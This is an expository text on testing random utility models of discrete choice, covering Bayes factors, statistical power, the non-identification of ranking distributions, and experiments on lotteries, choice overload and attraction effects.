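All the tests so far can only reject random utility or fail to reject it. A *Bayes factor* can also count in its favor. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis allows any choice probabilities and the other allows only rationalizable ones. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution over all possible choice probabilities, and updates it with the data. The Bayes factor for random utility is then

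the probability of random utility after seeing the data / its probability before.

Suppose the prior for three pairs makes all combinations of choice probabilities equally likely. Two thirds of these combinations satisfy the triangle inequalities. In the opening example, 100 choices per pair reduce the probability that the random utility model holds from 67% to about 0.13%, so the Bayes factor is about 500 to 1 against it. With 20 choices per pair, the Bayes factor is about 5 to 1 against it.

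With data from three pairs, random utility has a prior probability of 67%. The Bayes factor in its favor is its posterior probability divided by its prior probability, so it can't exceed 1.5. A model that allows most possible data gains little support when the data fit it. Data from every menu can give stronger support, because random utility is then more restrictive. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, by McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, considers all 26 menus from five alternatives. Under the paper's main prior, random utility has a probability of 6%, so the Bayes factor can reach about 17. Evidence against the model has no corresponding limit.

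The result depends on the prior. McCausland and colleagues use priors that allow choices from different menus to be related. The closer this relationship, the more probable random utility is before the data are seen, and the less a good fit can raise its probability. They repeated their analysis with nine priors. Evidence in favor of the model varied in strength but rarely became evidence against it, and strong evidence against it stayed strong. The priors that gave random utility the most support generally predicted people's choices less well, so an analyst who reports results from only one of these priors may exaggerate the support.

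Researchers can also use Bayes factors to combine weak evidence from many individuals without pooling their choices. Suppose each person satisfies random utility with probability q, and person i has Bayes factor Bᵢ. The combined Bayes factor, against the hypothesis that everyone's choice probabilities are unrestricted, is the product of (q Bᵢ + 1 − q) over all people. If 100 people each have a Bayes factor of 2, no single person provides much evidence, but for q = 0.9 the combined Bayes factor is 1.9^100, or about 10^28.

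*Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) offers the R package multinomineq, which handles choices from larger sets as well as pairs. The computation becomes difficult when random utility has a very low prior probability, because few simulated draws satisfy it. McCausland and colleagues consider their methods feasible for up to six or perhaps seven alternatives.

### Choosing a test

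Data from one person usually include too few choices per menu for large-sample approximations. Bayes factors don't rely on these approximations, so they are the best option when each menu appears only a few times. If every menu is a pair and the person chooses from each at least 15 times, an order-constrained test is a reasonable alternative. It needs no prior and automatically allows for different numbers of choices from different pairs.

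For samples of many people with hundreds of answers per menu, the Kitamura–Stoye test and the numerical delta method are more suitable. Both work for any collection of menus without needing a list of inequalities. The Kitamura–Stoye test has more detailed published evidence on its performance in moderate samples, while the numerical delta method has fast software for large problems. Each has a tuning parameter (τ and ε, respectively) that an analyst could adjust to get the result they want, so it is best to fix its value before seeing the data and report how the p-value changes with other values.

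### Choices that are not independent

The standard error in the opening example assumed 300 independent choices. Suppose instead that one person made all of them, but made a new decision only every fourth time a pair appeared and otherwise repeated the last answer from memory. The 100 choices from each pair would then include only 25 independent ones. The standard error would double to 0.15, and z would fall from 3.3 to 1.7.

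McCausland and colleagues looked for dependence between repeated choices in people who chose six times from each of ten pairs. Someone who changes her mind during the experiment may choose one alternative in the early trials and the other in all later ones. If she chose each alternative three times, only 2 of the 20 possible orders have this pattern, so it should be uncommon when choices are independent. A test based on the number of pairs with this pattern gave p-values below 0.05 for 12 of 141 people, compared with about 7 expected by chance. One person showed the pattern in all ten pairs.

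If a person follows one random utility model early in the experiment and another later, and the experimenter spreads the menus evenly over both periods, her overall choice probabilities are a mixture of the two models' probabilities and are still consistent with random utility. But the formulas for independent choices may give the wrong standard error.

When many people each answer several menus, each person's answers are related. Suppose that 100 people each answer all three pairs once. For each person, we count how many of the three choices go in the direction of the cycle. The triangle sum is the average count, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the counts divided by 10. If 25 people have a count of 3 and 75 have a count of 2, the sum is 2.25 and the standard error is 0.043. If 75 people have a count of 3 and 25 have a count of 0, the sum is still 2.25, but the standard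 error is 0.13. The formula for independent choices gives 0.075 in both cases. A bootstrap can account for these relationships by resampling people instead of single choices.

### Power and sample size

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false model. For three pairs that form a cycle, the number of choices needed for a given power grows rapidly as the probabilities approach the limit of 2/3.

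| True probability in each pair | Triangle sum | Choices per pair for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 56 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 390 |
| 0.68 | 2.04 | 2,500 |

These figures are for a one-sided z test at the 5% level, and the first is rough because the sample is small. Small violations of regularity also take large samples to detect. In the altered 40/30/30 example, a was chosen 35% of the time from {a, c} and 40% from the full menu. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 1,160 choices from each menu. Block–Marschak polynomials for small menus are harder to estimate because they combine many frequencies, each with its own sampling error. With ten alternatives, the polynomial for a pair adds and subtracts 256 frequencies.

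Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that enormous samples can be required to test a narrower hypothesis than random utility, that choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in a logit model. They derive a minimum number of choices below which no test can reliably detect every violation of a given size. When the data cover all menus, this minimum grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, and going from 10 to 20 alternatives multiplies it by about 23. For pairs, it grows only in proportion to the number of alternatives.

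These limits do not carry over directly to random utility. Seshadri and Ugander's proof uses violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives that are small departures from even splits. Such departures can still fit random utility perfectly, in which case a test of random utility doesn't need to detect them. With pairs from up to five alternatives, frequencies fit random utility if they satisfy every triangle inequality, and frequencies between 1/3 and 2/3 always do.

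Seshadri and Ugander's result doesn't settle whether random utility is easier to test. With complete data on many alternatives, some Block–Marschak polynomials are tiny even when choices split evenly in every menu. For ten alternatives, the smallest is 1/1,260. Fairly small departures from even splits could make some of these polynomials negative, so testing random utility may face a similar exponential limit.

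For both hypotheses, they recommend concentrating the available choices on the menus where violations would matter. They also review older tests of independence of irrelevant alternatives, some of which often rejected data simulated from logit models, even in very large samples. Before collecting data, an experimenter can check for this problem by simulating choices with the planned menus and sample sizes. Simulations from a population on the surface of the polytope show how often the test falsely rejects the model, and simulations from a population that violates the model show the test's power.

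### What a non-rejection means

When a test doesn't reject, the data are compatible with random utility, but they may be just as compatible with serious violations. *Constrained statistical inference* explains that when the null hypothesis is a set of inequalities, a non-rejection means only that the constrained model fits no significantly worse than the unconstrained one. In the opening example, the test didn't reject with 20 choices per pair, even though the observed frequencies formed a strong cycle.

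We can calculate a confidence interval for the distance to find out how large or small the violation could be. Chang and colleagues use the fact that an error in the frequencies can't change the distance by more than the size of the error. Their interval extends on either side of the observed distance by the 95th percentile of the sampling error across resamples, with the lower end cut off at zero.

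Suppose that three pairs form a cycle and that the observed choices follow the direction of the cycle exactly 2/3 of the time in each pair. These frequencies fit a random utility model, so the observed distance is zero. With 100 choices per pair, the interval for the true distance runs from 0 to 0.19. A population that chooses in the direction of the cycle 70% of the time in each pair has a distance of 0.08, so the data can't rule it out. With 1,000 choices per pair, the interval ends at 0.06 and excludes that population's distance.

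## What a passed test reveals about the underlying rankings

With four or more alternatives, choice frequencies that fit random utility usually fit infinitely many populations of rankings, and these can differ greatly. This holds even if we know every choice probability exactly, so a larger sample doesn't remove the ambiguity.

The standard example, from the mathematician Peter Fishburn, compares two populations. In the first, half the people have the ranking abcd (from best to worst) and half have badc. In the second, half have abdc and half have bacd. The two populations choose each option equally often from every menu.

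| Menu | Choices in either population |
|---|---|
| Any menu with both a and b | Half take a, half take b |
| Any menu with only one of a and b | Everyone takes that one |
| {c, d} | Half take c, half take d |

The two populations have no ranking in common. In the first, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the second, nobody who prefers a to b prefers c to d. No menu can reveal this difference, because people choose c or d only when a and b are both missing, so no single choice depends on both comparisons.

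### Questions with a single answer

All the populations that fit complete data have the same Block–Marschak polynomials. The polynomial K(D, x) is the share of people who rank x above the rest of D and below everything outside D, so we can compute any sum of these shares. For example, the share of people who rank x third out of five alternatives is the sum of K(D, x) over all menus D that contain x and two others.

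| Question | Answer from complete data |
|---|---|
| How many people would take x from a given menu? | Exact |
| How many people rank x third? | Exact |
| How many people who take a from the full menu would take b if a were withdrawn? | Exact |
| How many people prefer both a to b and c to d? | Often only a range |
| How many people have the ranking abcd? | Often only a range |

The share of people who rank a first and b second in X equals the rise in b's share when a is removed, p(b, X∖{a}) − p(b, X). A shop therefore doesn't need the full distribution of rankings to work out where the buyers of a discontinued product will go.

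Caradonna and Turansick's *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (2026) describes exactly how populations that fit the same data can differ. If two people have the same top k alternatives, even if they order them differently, they can exchange their rankings of the remaining alternatives without changing their combined choices from any menu. Neither person's choice changes when a menu includes one of the top k, and the two exchange choices when it doesn't. Fishburn's second population results from such an exchange between abcd and badc, with k = 2.

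Caradonna and Turansick prove that two populations make the same choices from all menus exactly when one can be turned into the other by a finite sequence of these exchanges, each applied to equal shares of people. Some pairs of populations require more than one exchange. For example, a population split equally among abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe is indistinguishable from one split equally among abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. We first exchange the last four places of abcdef and baefcd, which gives abefcd and bacdef. We then exchange the last two places of bacdef and cdbafe, which gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

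### How much is missing

Complete data on n alternatives contain (n − 2)·2^(n−1) + 1 free numbers, while a distribution over rankings has n! − 1.

| Alternatives | Free numbers in the data | Free numbers in the distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 49 | 119 | 70 |
| 6 | 129 | 719 | 590 |
| 10 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 | 3,624,702 |

With four alternatives, there is one missing number for each of the six possible sets of top two alternatives. Four rankings share each set. For {a, b}, these are abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. From the data, we can work out the total share of people with these four rankings, how many of them prefer a to b, and how many prefer c to d. We can't work out how many have both preferences, so one number remains unknown for each set.

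### Bounds on the share of one ranking

We can't always calculate the share of people with a particular ranking, but we can put bounds on it. With four alternatives a, b, c and d, let t be the share of all people whose top two are a and b, in either order. Let u be the share of all people who rank a first and b second, and v the share of all people who rank c third and d fourth. All three are sums of Block–Marschak polynomials. The share with the ranking abcd is then at least u + v − t, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of u and v. Any value in this range is possible.

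Caradonna and Turansick give an example in which voters rank four transport policies: high-speed rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion charges (c) and bike lanes (d). In their population, 25% rank them abcd, 25% badc, 37.5% abdc and 12.5% bacd. An analyst who sees only the choice frequencies learns that everyone prefers a and b to c and d, that 62.5% prefer a to b, and that 62.5% prefer d to c. The share who rank them abdc could therefore be anything from 25% to 62.5%.

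The range of possible shares for a ranking can include zero even when the data fit the model perfectly. If people split evenly on every menu drawn from four alternatives, all 24 rankings could be equally common, with a share of about 4.2% each. But each ranking's share could be anything from zero to 8.3%, and 12 of the 24 could be missing.

With more alternatives, we can find the bounds by linear programming. Caradonna and Turansick suggest starting from one population that fits and searching over the exchanges that keep every share nonnegative. This search is very fast in the voting example, where only one kind of exchange is possible. It helps less when every ranking could be present, because with six alternatives it then has 590 unknowns, compared with 719 in a direct search over populations.

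### Predicting choices from an unseen menu

When some menus are missing, populations that fit the data may differ in what they would choose from those menus, but the model still limits the possible choices. Suppose we have observed choices from all three pairs in {a, b, c} but not from the full menu. With three alternatives, regularity is the only restriction, so each alternative's share of choices from the full menu can't exceed its share in either pair that contains it.

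If every pair splits evenly, each alternative could get anywhere from 0% to 50% of choices from the full menu. A logit model would predict exactly a third for each, but that precision comes from the logit formula rather than the data. In the 40/30/30 population, the pairs limit a to 40%, b to 30% and c to 30%. These limits sum to 100%, so each alternative must reach its limit, and we can predict the full-menu shares exactly from the pairs alone.

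For larger problems, we can find the lowest and highest values of the unseen probability by searching the same completions of the data as in Turansick's test, those with no negative Block–Marschak polynomial. These bounds also provide a further test of the model. If the experimenter later offers the menu and the true choice probability is outside the bounds, no random utility model fits the combined data. We learn very little from the bounds about an entirely new alternative, which could take any share of any menu because people might rank it anywhere.

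### When only one population fits

Some data with four or more alternatives do determine the whole distribution. Turansick found the exact condition, which Doignon and Saito restate in simpler terms. A population is the only one that fits complete data if and only if it doesn't contain two rankings that

- have the same top k alternatives for some k,
- order those k alternatives differently, and
- order the remaining alternatives differently.

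Two such rankings could exchange their lower parts and produce a different population with the same choices.

A population with the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc meets the condition whatever their shares, because no two of these rankings have the same set of top one, two or three alternatives. This extends the 40/30/30 example, whose rankings also start at different points of a single cycle.

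The condition is easy to check once a program has found a population of rankings that fits the data. With complete data on six alternatives, 130 rankings are always enough to fit, so there are at most 8,385 pairs to compare. If the population fails the check, Fishburn's example appears within some set of four alternatives, possibly with unequal shares.

For most populations, choice frequencies don't determine a unique distribution over rankings. Turansick shows that with four or more alternatives, the distribution is never unique if every ranking has a positive share, which rules out uniqueness for all logit and probit data. He also shows that when the data don't determine every ranking's share, they don't determine which rankings are present either.

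Sampling error makes uniqueness hard to establish. Uniqueness requires some Block–Marschak polynomials to be exactly zero, and a finite sample can't show that a probability is zero rather than very small. If the observed frequencies are outside the random utility polytope, the nearest rationalizable probabilities are on its surface, where some polynomials are zero by construction. A fitted population may therefore look unique only because the frequencies were projected onto that surface.

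### Choosing one population by assumption

An analyst who needs a single distribution over rankings can add an assumption that selects one. Suleymanov (2024), in *Branching-independent random utility model*, assumes that among people with the same set of top k alternatives, the order of the top k is independent of the order of the rest. In Fishburn's example, this assumption gives each of the four rankings a share of 25%.

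For any rationalizable complete dataset, exactly one distribution with this property fits the data. The traveler's rule produces this distribution, because at each node the traveler picks her next arrow without regard to how she got there. The usual population behind a logit model also has this property. Each person draws a favorite by the logit formula, then a second choice from the remaining alternatives by the same formula, and so on. Assuming this property never rules out rationalizable data, so choice frequencies can't provide evidence for or against it.

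Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) take a different approach for alternatives that can be naturally ordered, for example by price. They assume that people can be lined up so that, for any two alternatives, once someone prefers the more expensive one, everyone further along does too. At most one distribution of rankings with this *single-crossing* property fits the data.

This is a reasonable assumption when people differ in only one relevant way. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) notes that it holds for choices between lotteries if people differ only in how risk-averse they are and all maximize expected utility with the same type of risk aversion, either constant absolute or constant relative.

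Single crossing is much more restrictive than random utility. Each pair of alternatives can switch order only once along the line, so a population choosing among n alternatives can have at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings. This allows 7 of the 24 rankings of four alternatives and 46 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten. The 40/30/30 population violates single crossing under any order of the alternatives, because whichever of its three rankings is in the middle of the line, some pair switches order before it and switches back after it.

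Caradonna and Turansick propose a weaker condition, *swap progressivity*, that avoids this problem. It also requires people to be arranged in a line, but it compares two people only when they have the same top k alternatives for some k, including k = 0. The next alternative in the ranking of the person further along the line must then be the same as the other person's next alternative, or higher in the natural order. For any rationalizable complete data, exactly one distribution over rankings both fits the data and satisfies swap progressivity. It is the single-crossing distribution whenever one exists.

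The table shows what these assumptions imply for the voting example. The orders in the last two rows run from the most expensive policy to the cheapest.

| | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Independence | 23.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Single crossing, order a, b, c, d | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Single crossing, order a, b, d, c | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

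All four populations make the same choices from every menu. Reversing the order of the two cheapest policies moves the estimate for abdc from one end of its possible range to the other. An analyst who reports such an estimate should therefore justify the assumption on grounds other than the choice data and report the bounds.

We can also get a unique distribution over rankings by fixing in advance which rankings people may have. Chambers and Turansick (2025) prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that such a list can contain at most (n − 2)·2^(n−1) + 2 rankings, one more than the number of independent choice frequencies in the data. With a longer list, two different populations can always produce the same choice frequencies. The limit is 50 of the 120 rankings for five alternatives and 1,794 of the 362,880 for nine, so with nine the analyst must rule out more than 99.5%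 of all rankings before looking at the data.

### Choices between lotteries

For lotteries, economic theory specifies which preferences are allowed. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that if everyone maximizes expected utility, choice frequencies from all menus of lotteries uniquely determine the distribution of preferences.

Lotteries help because one choice can depend on how a person values two different prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $10, $20 and $30, and everyone's utility is 0 for $0 and 1 for $30. In one population, half the people have utilities of 0.2 for $10 and 0.6 for $20, and the other half have 0.4 and 0.8. In a second population, half have 0.2 and 0.8, and half have 0.4 and 0.6. Offering people $10 for sure against various chances of winning $30 shows how the utility of $10 varies from person to person, and doing the same with $20 shows how the utility of $20 varies, but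 both populations would give the same results in each experiment.

Now each person chooses between a lottery that pays $10 or $20 with equal probability and a 45% chance of $30. The utility of the first lottery is the average of the person's utilities for $10 and $20, and the utility of the second is 0.45. In the first population, the average is 0.4 for half the people and 0.6 for the rest, so half choose the first lottery. In the second population, it is 0.5 for everyone, so everyone chooses the first lottery.

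*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin 2026) gives a short proof that choices between suitable lotteries identify the joint distribution of the utilities. These choices reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, those distributions determine the joint distribution. The proof uses infinitely many menus, so an experiment can only approximate it.

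Assuming expected utility can sometimes ensure that only one population of rankings fits the choice frequencies, even with only a few lotteries. Caradonna and Turansick consider four lotteries for which expected utility, together with a preference for more money, allows only 5 of the 24 rankings. Three of the five place c and d in the top two positions: dcba, dcab and cdab. Exchanging the lower parts of dcba and cdab would produce cdba, which expected utility rules out, so no two different permitted populations make the same choices.

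People often violate expected utility, for instance by giving extra weight to certainty, so Lin asks which more general theories still give uniqueness.

| Theory of choice between lotteries | Is the distribution unique? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility, three prizes | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility, four or more prizes | No |
| Betweenness preferences | No |

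Disappointment aversion adds one number per person to expected utility, which changes the weight she gives to outcomes better than the lottery's overall value. Weighted expected utility gives each prize a weight as well as a utility. Both theories satisfy betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either of them. In Lin's counterexample for betweenness, a version of Fishburn's, two people swap their preferences among all the lotteries worse than the middle prize.

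The number of unknowns doesn't explain these results. Lin points out that uniqueness also holds for maxmin expected utility, a theory in which each person may hold an infinite set of beliefs about the probabilities. It isn't yet clear in general which theories give uniqueness.

### Recording more than one choice per person

An experimenter can collect more informative data instead of making assumptions about preferences. *Random Non-Expected Utility* notes that recording the same person's choices from several menus can make the distribution easier to recover. In Fishburn's example, two menus are enough to tell the two populations apart. If each person chooses once from {a, b} and once from {c, d}, everyone who takes a also takes c in the first population, but nobody who takes a takes c in the second.

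Recording two choices from each person helps only if each person keeps the same ranking for both. If people draw a new ranking every time, the two choices are independent in both populations, and the extra data don't show which preferences occur together in the same person. Pooling the answers before saving them also loses this information, so experimenters should keep an identifier for each person.

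### Strength of preference

Choice frequencies don't measure how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, so even if they determine a unique distribution over rankings, we can't infer which alternative would benefit people more in total. Suppose 60% of people choose a over b. If everyone gains one unit of utility from getting their favorite, a gives the higher total, but b does if the people who prefer it gain ten units and the rest still gain one.

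The scores in a logit model are estimated from how often people choose each alternative, not how strongly they prefer it. A difference of 1 between two scores means only that people choose the higher-scoring alternative over the other 73% of the time. The same caution applies to reward models fitted to preference labels.

Choices between lotteries reveal more, because they show what risks a person would take to get a better prize. Someone indifferent between $10 for sure and a 40% chance of $30 has a utility of 0.4 for $10 on the scale used above. But setting the utility of $30 at 1 for everyone is a convention, and people's choices between lotteries can't show whether $30 matters equally to a rich person and a poor one.

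## What tests on people have found and how to read a rejection

Tests usually find little evidence against random utility when people choose among a few options that are easy to compare. The clearest rejections come from experiments that make the options hard to evaluate and offer a simple default. A rejection alone is not enough to identify the cause, because several kinds of behavior, and some mistakes in design, can lead to violations of the same inequality.

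### Testing people one at a time

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to get people to make cyclical choices between lotteries. The chance of winning rose in small steps from one lottery to the next as the prize fell. He expected people to compare similar lotteries by prize, because the chances looked almost the same, and very different lotteries by expected payoff. Someone who does this picks the bigger prize at every small step but the better chance when comparing the two extremes, which completes a cycle. Some participants chose this way.

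Random utility allows such cycles if the majorities are not too large. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober analyzed the choices of 18 people who chose 20 times between each pair of five similar lotteries. They concluded that transitive preferences that vary from one choice to the next could explain nearly all the data. McCausland and colleagues describe a later Bayesian analysis of these choices. It tested weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles however small the majorities, and found more than negligible evidence against that condition for only two people, with Bayes factors of about 6 and 24.

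Choices from pairs can't reveal violations of regularity, so McCausland and colleagues used every menu of two or more lotteries. They updated Tversky's prizes to 2014 dollars and had 141 people, most of them young adults, choose six times from each of the 26 menus. They also mixed in forty trials with other lotteries, which made earlier answers harder to remember. At the end, each participant played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

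| Bayes factor | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.5 in favor of random utility | 22 |
| Less than 2.7 in favor | 93 |
| Less than 2.7 against | 17 |
| 2.7 to 20 against | 5 |
| More than 50 against | 4 |

Four people clearly violated random utility. Nobody's choices provided strong evidence for it, partly because each person chose only six times from each menu, so the standard error of a choice frequency can be as high as 20 percentage points. Together, the data strongly favor the hypothesis that most people satisfy random utility but some don't. The most plausible share who satisfy it is between 80% and 96%. This range is wide because the evidence about most individuals is too weak to classify them.

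The results are mainly evidence about regularity. They provide very little evidence about the Block–Marschak inequalities that go beyond it, because the data barely changed the probability that choice probabilities satisfying regularity also satisfy random utility, which was 73% under the main prior.

### Testing a population

McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, pooled the choices of 1,042 Canadian adults. The online survey covered 32 topics, including pizzas, paintings, phone plans and flights, with five options for each. Each participant saw only one menu per topic, so memory and boredom could not make choices on the same topic depend on one another. About 40 people saw each menu.

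For most subjects, the Bayes factor slightly favored random utility or was close to 1. The combined evidence across subjects was quite favorable to random utility. The evidence for any single subject could not have been overwhelming, because choices from different menus were already closely related under the unrestricted model used for comparison, much as they are under random utility.

The experiment could also have missed sizable violations. With 40 people per menu, a simple z test would have 80% power only if adding an option raised another option's share from about 50% to nearly 80%. The triangle inequality was even easier to satisfy, because differences in taste tend to pull pooled shares toward the middle, where they can't violate it.

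The same data did reject a narrower class of models, in which the utilities of different options vary independently, as in logit. In these models, an option's share of choices from a combined menu must be at least the product of its shares from the two smaller menus that make it up. People's choices strongly violated this condition when they were asked which city is furthest north, which flight to take and which payment to accept.

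### Options that take effort to understand

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, varied how hard it was to understand the options. They recruited 2,135 people online to choose among up to five lotteries and a default that paid 12 tokens for certain. To work out each prize, participants had to add and subtract five two-digit numbers at the hardest level and three at the medium level. At the easiest level, the prize was shown. Each person faced one or two menus and chose from each at all three levels, which gave 12,297 choices.

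The experiment compared random utility with *limited consideration*, the idea that people choose the best of the options they have examined but don't examine them all. The main version tested was the *logit attention model*. It gives every set of lotteries a weight, and the probability that someone considers exactly the set D is

D's weight / the total weight of all sets that the menu contains, including the empty set.

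She then takes the best lottery in D, or the default if D is empty.

| Hypothesis tested | p-value, random utility | p-value, logit attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model fits easy choices | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Model fits medium choices | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Model fits hard choices | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model fits all choices pooled | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| Same preferences at all three levels | below 0.002 | 0.66 |

Random utility fits the easy choices and the hard choices separately, but no single distribution over rankings fits all three levels of difficulty. The menus and payoffs were the same throughout, so a chooser who examined everything would have had no reason to choose differently from one level to the next. The logit attention model can explain the difference without any change in preferences. Its estimate of the share of people who considered all five lotteries fell from 91% at the easiest level to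 62% at the medium level and 21% at the hardest.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Aguiar and colleagues describe the 12,297 choices as independent, but each person chose from the same menu three times, so the pooled sample may contain less information than that many independent choices would. The logit attention test also divides by the observed frequency of choosing the default, which magnifies sampling error when that frequency is low and could make the model hard to reject even if it is wrong.

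### Choice overload

*Choice overload* means that a larger menu makes people worse off, for instance by making them more likely to take the default or buy nothing. In a supermarket study, Iyengar and Lepper found that 12% of customers bought jam when six kinds were on display, but only 2% did when there were 24. The share who bought nothing therefore rose from 88% to 98%, which violates regularity. Later results conflict, and one review found an average effect of zero.

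*A Better Test of Choice Overload* argues that researchers have missed many cases of choice overload because they only check whether the default's share rises when options are added. Under random utility, its share should often fall substantially. Suppose 20% of people choose a when it is the only alternative to the default, the same is true of b and of c, and 40% choose an alternative when any two are offered. Then nobody prefers more than one of the three to the default, so 60% must choose an alternative when all three are offered. If only 50% do, random utility fails, even though the default's share fell with each added option.

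In the paper's own experiment, 1,832 people could keep a default worth 7 points or switch to another option, with each point worth 50 cents. The 12 other options were sums written out in words, and only two were worth more than the default. Each person saw the full menu and nine of the 78 possible menus with one or two options besides the default.

| Menu | Share who kept the default |
|---|---|
| Default and an 8-point option | 9.0% |
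| The same, plus any one other option | 11.4% to 21.3% |
| Default and all 12 options | 22.3% |

Adding any of the 11 other options to the first menu made people more likely to keep the default. The test rejected random utility with a p-value of essentially zero, and with a p-value of 0.005 when the full menu was excluded.

To locate the violation, the paper added new types of chooser to the model. The model was still rejected when people could switch to the default on the full menu (p = 0.005), but not when they could also switch on every menu with two options besides the default (p = 0.65). Overload therefore seems to have started with only two sums to work out. The observed frequencies are compatible with at most 87% of people following a fixed ranking, although sampling error alone would push this figure below 100%.

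A conventional study would probably have missed the effect. Averaged over the small menus, 71% of people kept the default, far more than on the full menu. If the experimenters had used only one small menu, picked at random, they would have had about a 15% chance of finding a significant violation, because only 12 of the 78 small menus showed one.

An earlier pilot for this experiment had 25 alternatives. Chang and colleagues reanalyzed it in 2026, comparing p-values from the full data with those from random selections of 12 options plus the default. The full-data p-values were at or below the 25th percentile of those from the random selections, which suggests that including more alternatives can strengthen the evidence against random utility.

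Aguiar and colleagues found no statistical support for overload, but their results don't rule it out. On average, their participants took the default less often from larger menus. But random utility may require a steeper fall than the one they observed, and in one of their regressions, larger menus were associated with more default choices at the medium and hard levels.

### Why the verdicts differ

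Tests on everyday spending have been less conclusive. Kitamura and Stoye applied their test to British household survey data and found no significant violation. Such data offer few chances to find one, because if people's total spending grows faster than prices, they can still afford everything they could the year before, so their purchases in the two years can't contradict each other.

The table compares the four main experiments.

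| Experiment | Data tested | Menus | Choices per menu | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCausland and colleagues, lotteries | Individuals | 26 | 6 per person | Clear violations by 4 of 141 people |
| McCausland and colleagues, 32 subjects | Population | 26 per subject | About 40 | Slight support for most subjects |
| Aguiar and colleagues | Population | 31 | About 130 per level | Rejection when levels are pooled |
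| *A Better Test of Choice Overload* | Population | 79 | About 210, and 1,832 for the full menu | Clear rejection |

Pooling can hide a minority who violate the model. Suppose the four violators in the lottery experiment each broke the same regularity condition by 30 percentage points. In the pooled data this would amount to less than 1 point, and the other 137 people could easily offset it. A rejection based on pooled data doesn't show how many people violate the model.

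Sample size matters too. The two experiments that rejected random utility had several times as many choices per menu as the one with 32 subjects. But they also required mental arithmetic and offered a default that required none, so we can't tell from these studies alone whether the larger samples or the harder tasks led to the rejections. An experiment could settle this by giving large, randomly assigned groups the same menus with and without the arithmetic. Aguiar and colleagues came close to doing this, but in their data random utility did worst at the medium level of difficulty and best at the hardest.

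### Finding the cause of a rejection

The first step in interpreting a rejection is to find which inequality fails and which menus it compares. The next is to change one feature of the experiment and see whether the violation changes as it should if the suspected cause is right.

| Possible cause | What tends to fail | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | Regularity, for the option that resembles the decoy | Add a decoy that resembles the competitor instead |
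| Options not noticed | Regularity, for an option other than the default | Have people examine every option before choosing |
| Default effect or overload | Regularity or a higher-order inequality, for the default | Preselect a different option, or none |
| Drifting taste | Any inequality that compares early and late menus | Repeat one menu at the start and end |
| Different choosers | Any inequality that compares menus seen by different groups | Show one common menu to every group |
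| Position bias | Regularity, for an option that moves to a better position | Randomize the order and compare results by position |

The last three are worth checking first because they may have nothing to do with how people evaluate options. If the groups' choices from the common menu differ, the experimenter should reassign menus at random before drawing conclusions about preferences. Drift can be just as misleading if the menus weren't mixed evenly over the session. Suppose someone prefers b to a in the first half of a session and a to b in the second, and always ranks c last. If she sees {a, b} only early and {a, b, c} only late, a's share rises from zero in the smaller menu to 100% in the larger one.

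The *attraction effect*, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982, is the best-documented violation of regularity. Suppose half of buyers choose camera x over camera y, and the shop then adds a decoy z, which is the same as x but more expensive. The decoy is clearly worse than x but not clearly worse than y, and it makes x look like a better buy. If x's share rises to 60%, the Block–Marschak polynomial for x in {x, y} is −0.1, so a random utility model would need −10% of buyers to rank z first, x second and y last. If the shop instead adds a more expensive copy of y, the gain should go to y. McCausland and colleagues cite a survey that describes the effect as highly robust.

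Limited consideration can produce the same pattern without a decoy. Suppose everyone ranks a first, b second and c last, but each person looks at only the first two options on a randomly ordered list. From {a, b}, everyone takes a. From {a, b, c}, a third of people see only b and c, so they take b. Adding the worst option has raised b's share from zero to a third. Researchers can identify the cause by sorting the answers by list position, because nobody takes b when a is among the first two. The violation would disappear if people examined all three options, whereas an attraction effect should remain.

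This example also shows that people who stop looking after the first few options can cause a rejection even when the order is randomized. Aguiar and colleagues found that people were more likely to take a lottery listed immediately after the default, increasingly so as the choices got harder. They use "attraction effect" for any case in which a new option raises another's share, so the violations they found at the medium difficulty level may come from incomplete search rather than from decoys.

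An analyst can also test an attention model directly. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *A random attention and utility model*, allow both attention and preferences to vary and need choices from only some of the menus. They restrict how attention may respond when the menu changes, because an attention model without such a restriction could explain any choices.

A preference for the default is by itself consistent with random utility, because the model can assign some people rankings that put the default first. The model fails when the default's appeal depends on the size of the menu. If the excess choices move to whichever option the experimenter preselects, preselection is responsible. If they stay with the original default, people may be avoiding the effort of evaluating the other options, and simplifying those options should reduce the excess. Analysts can check such explanations on larger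 problems by adapting the software of Chang and colleagues to include additional types of chooser.

A rejection may have more than one cause. An analyst who tries many follow-up tests on the same data will eventually find one that seems to explain the rejection, so it is better to choose the test in advance and run it on new participants.

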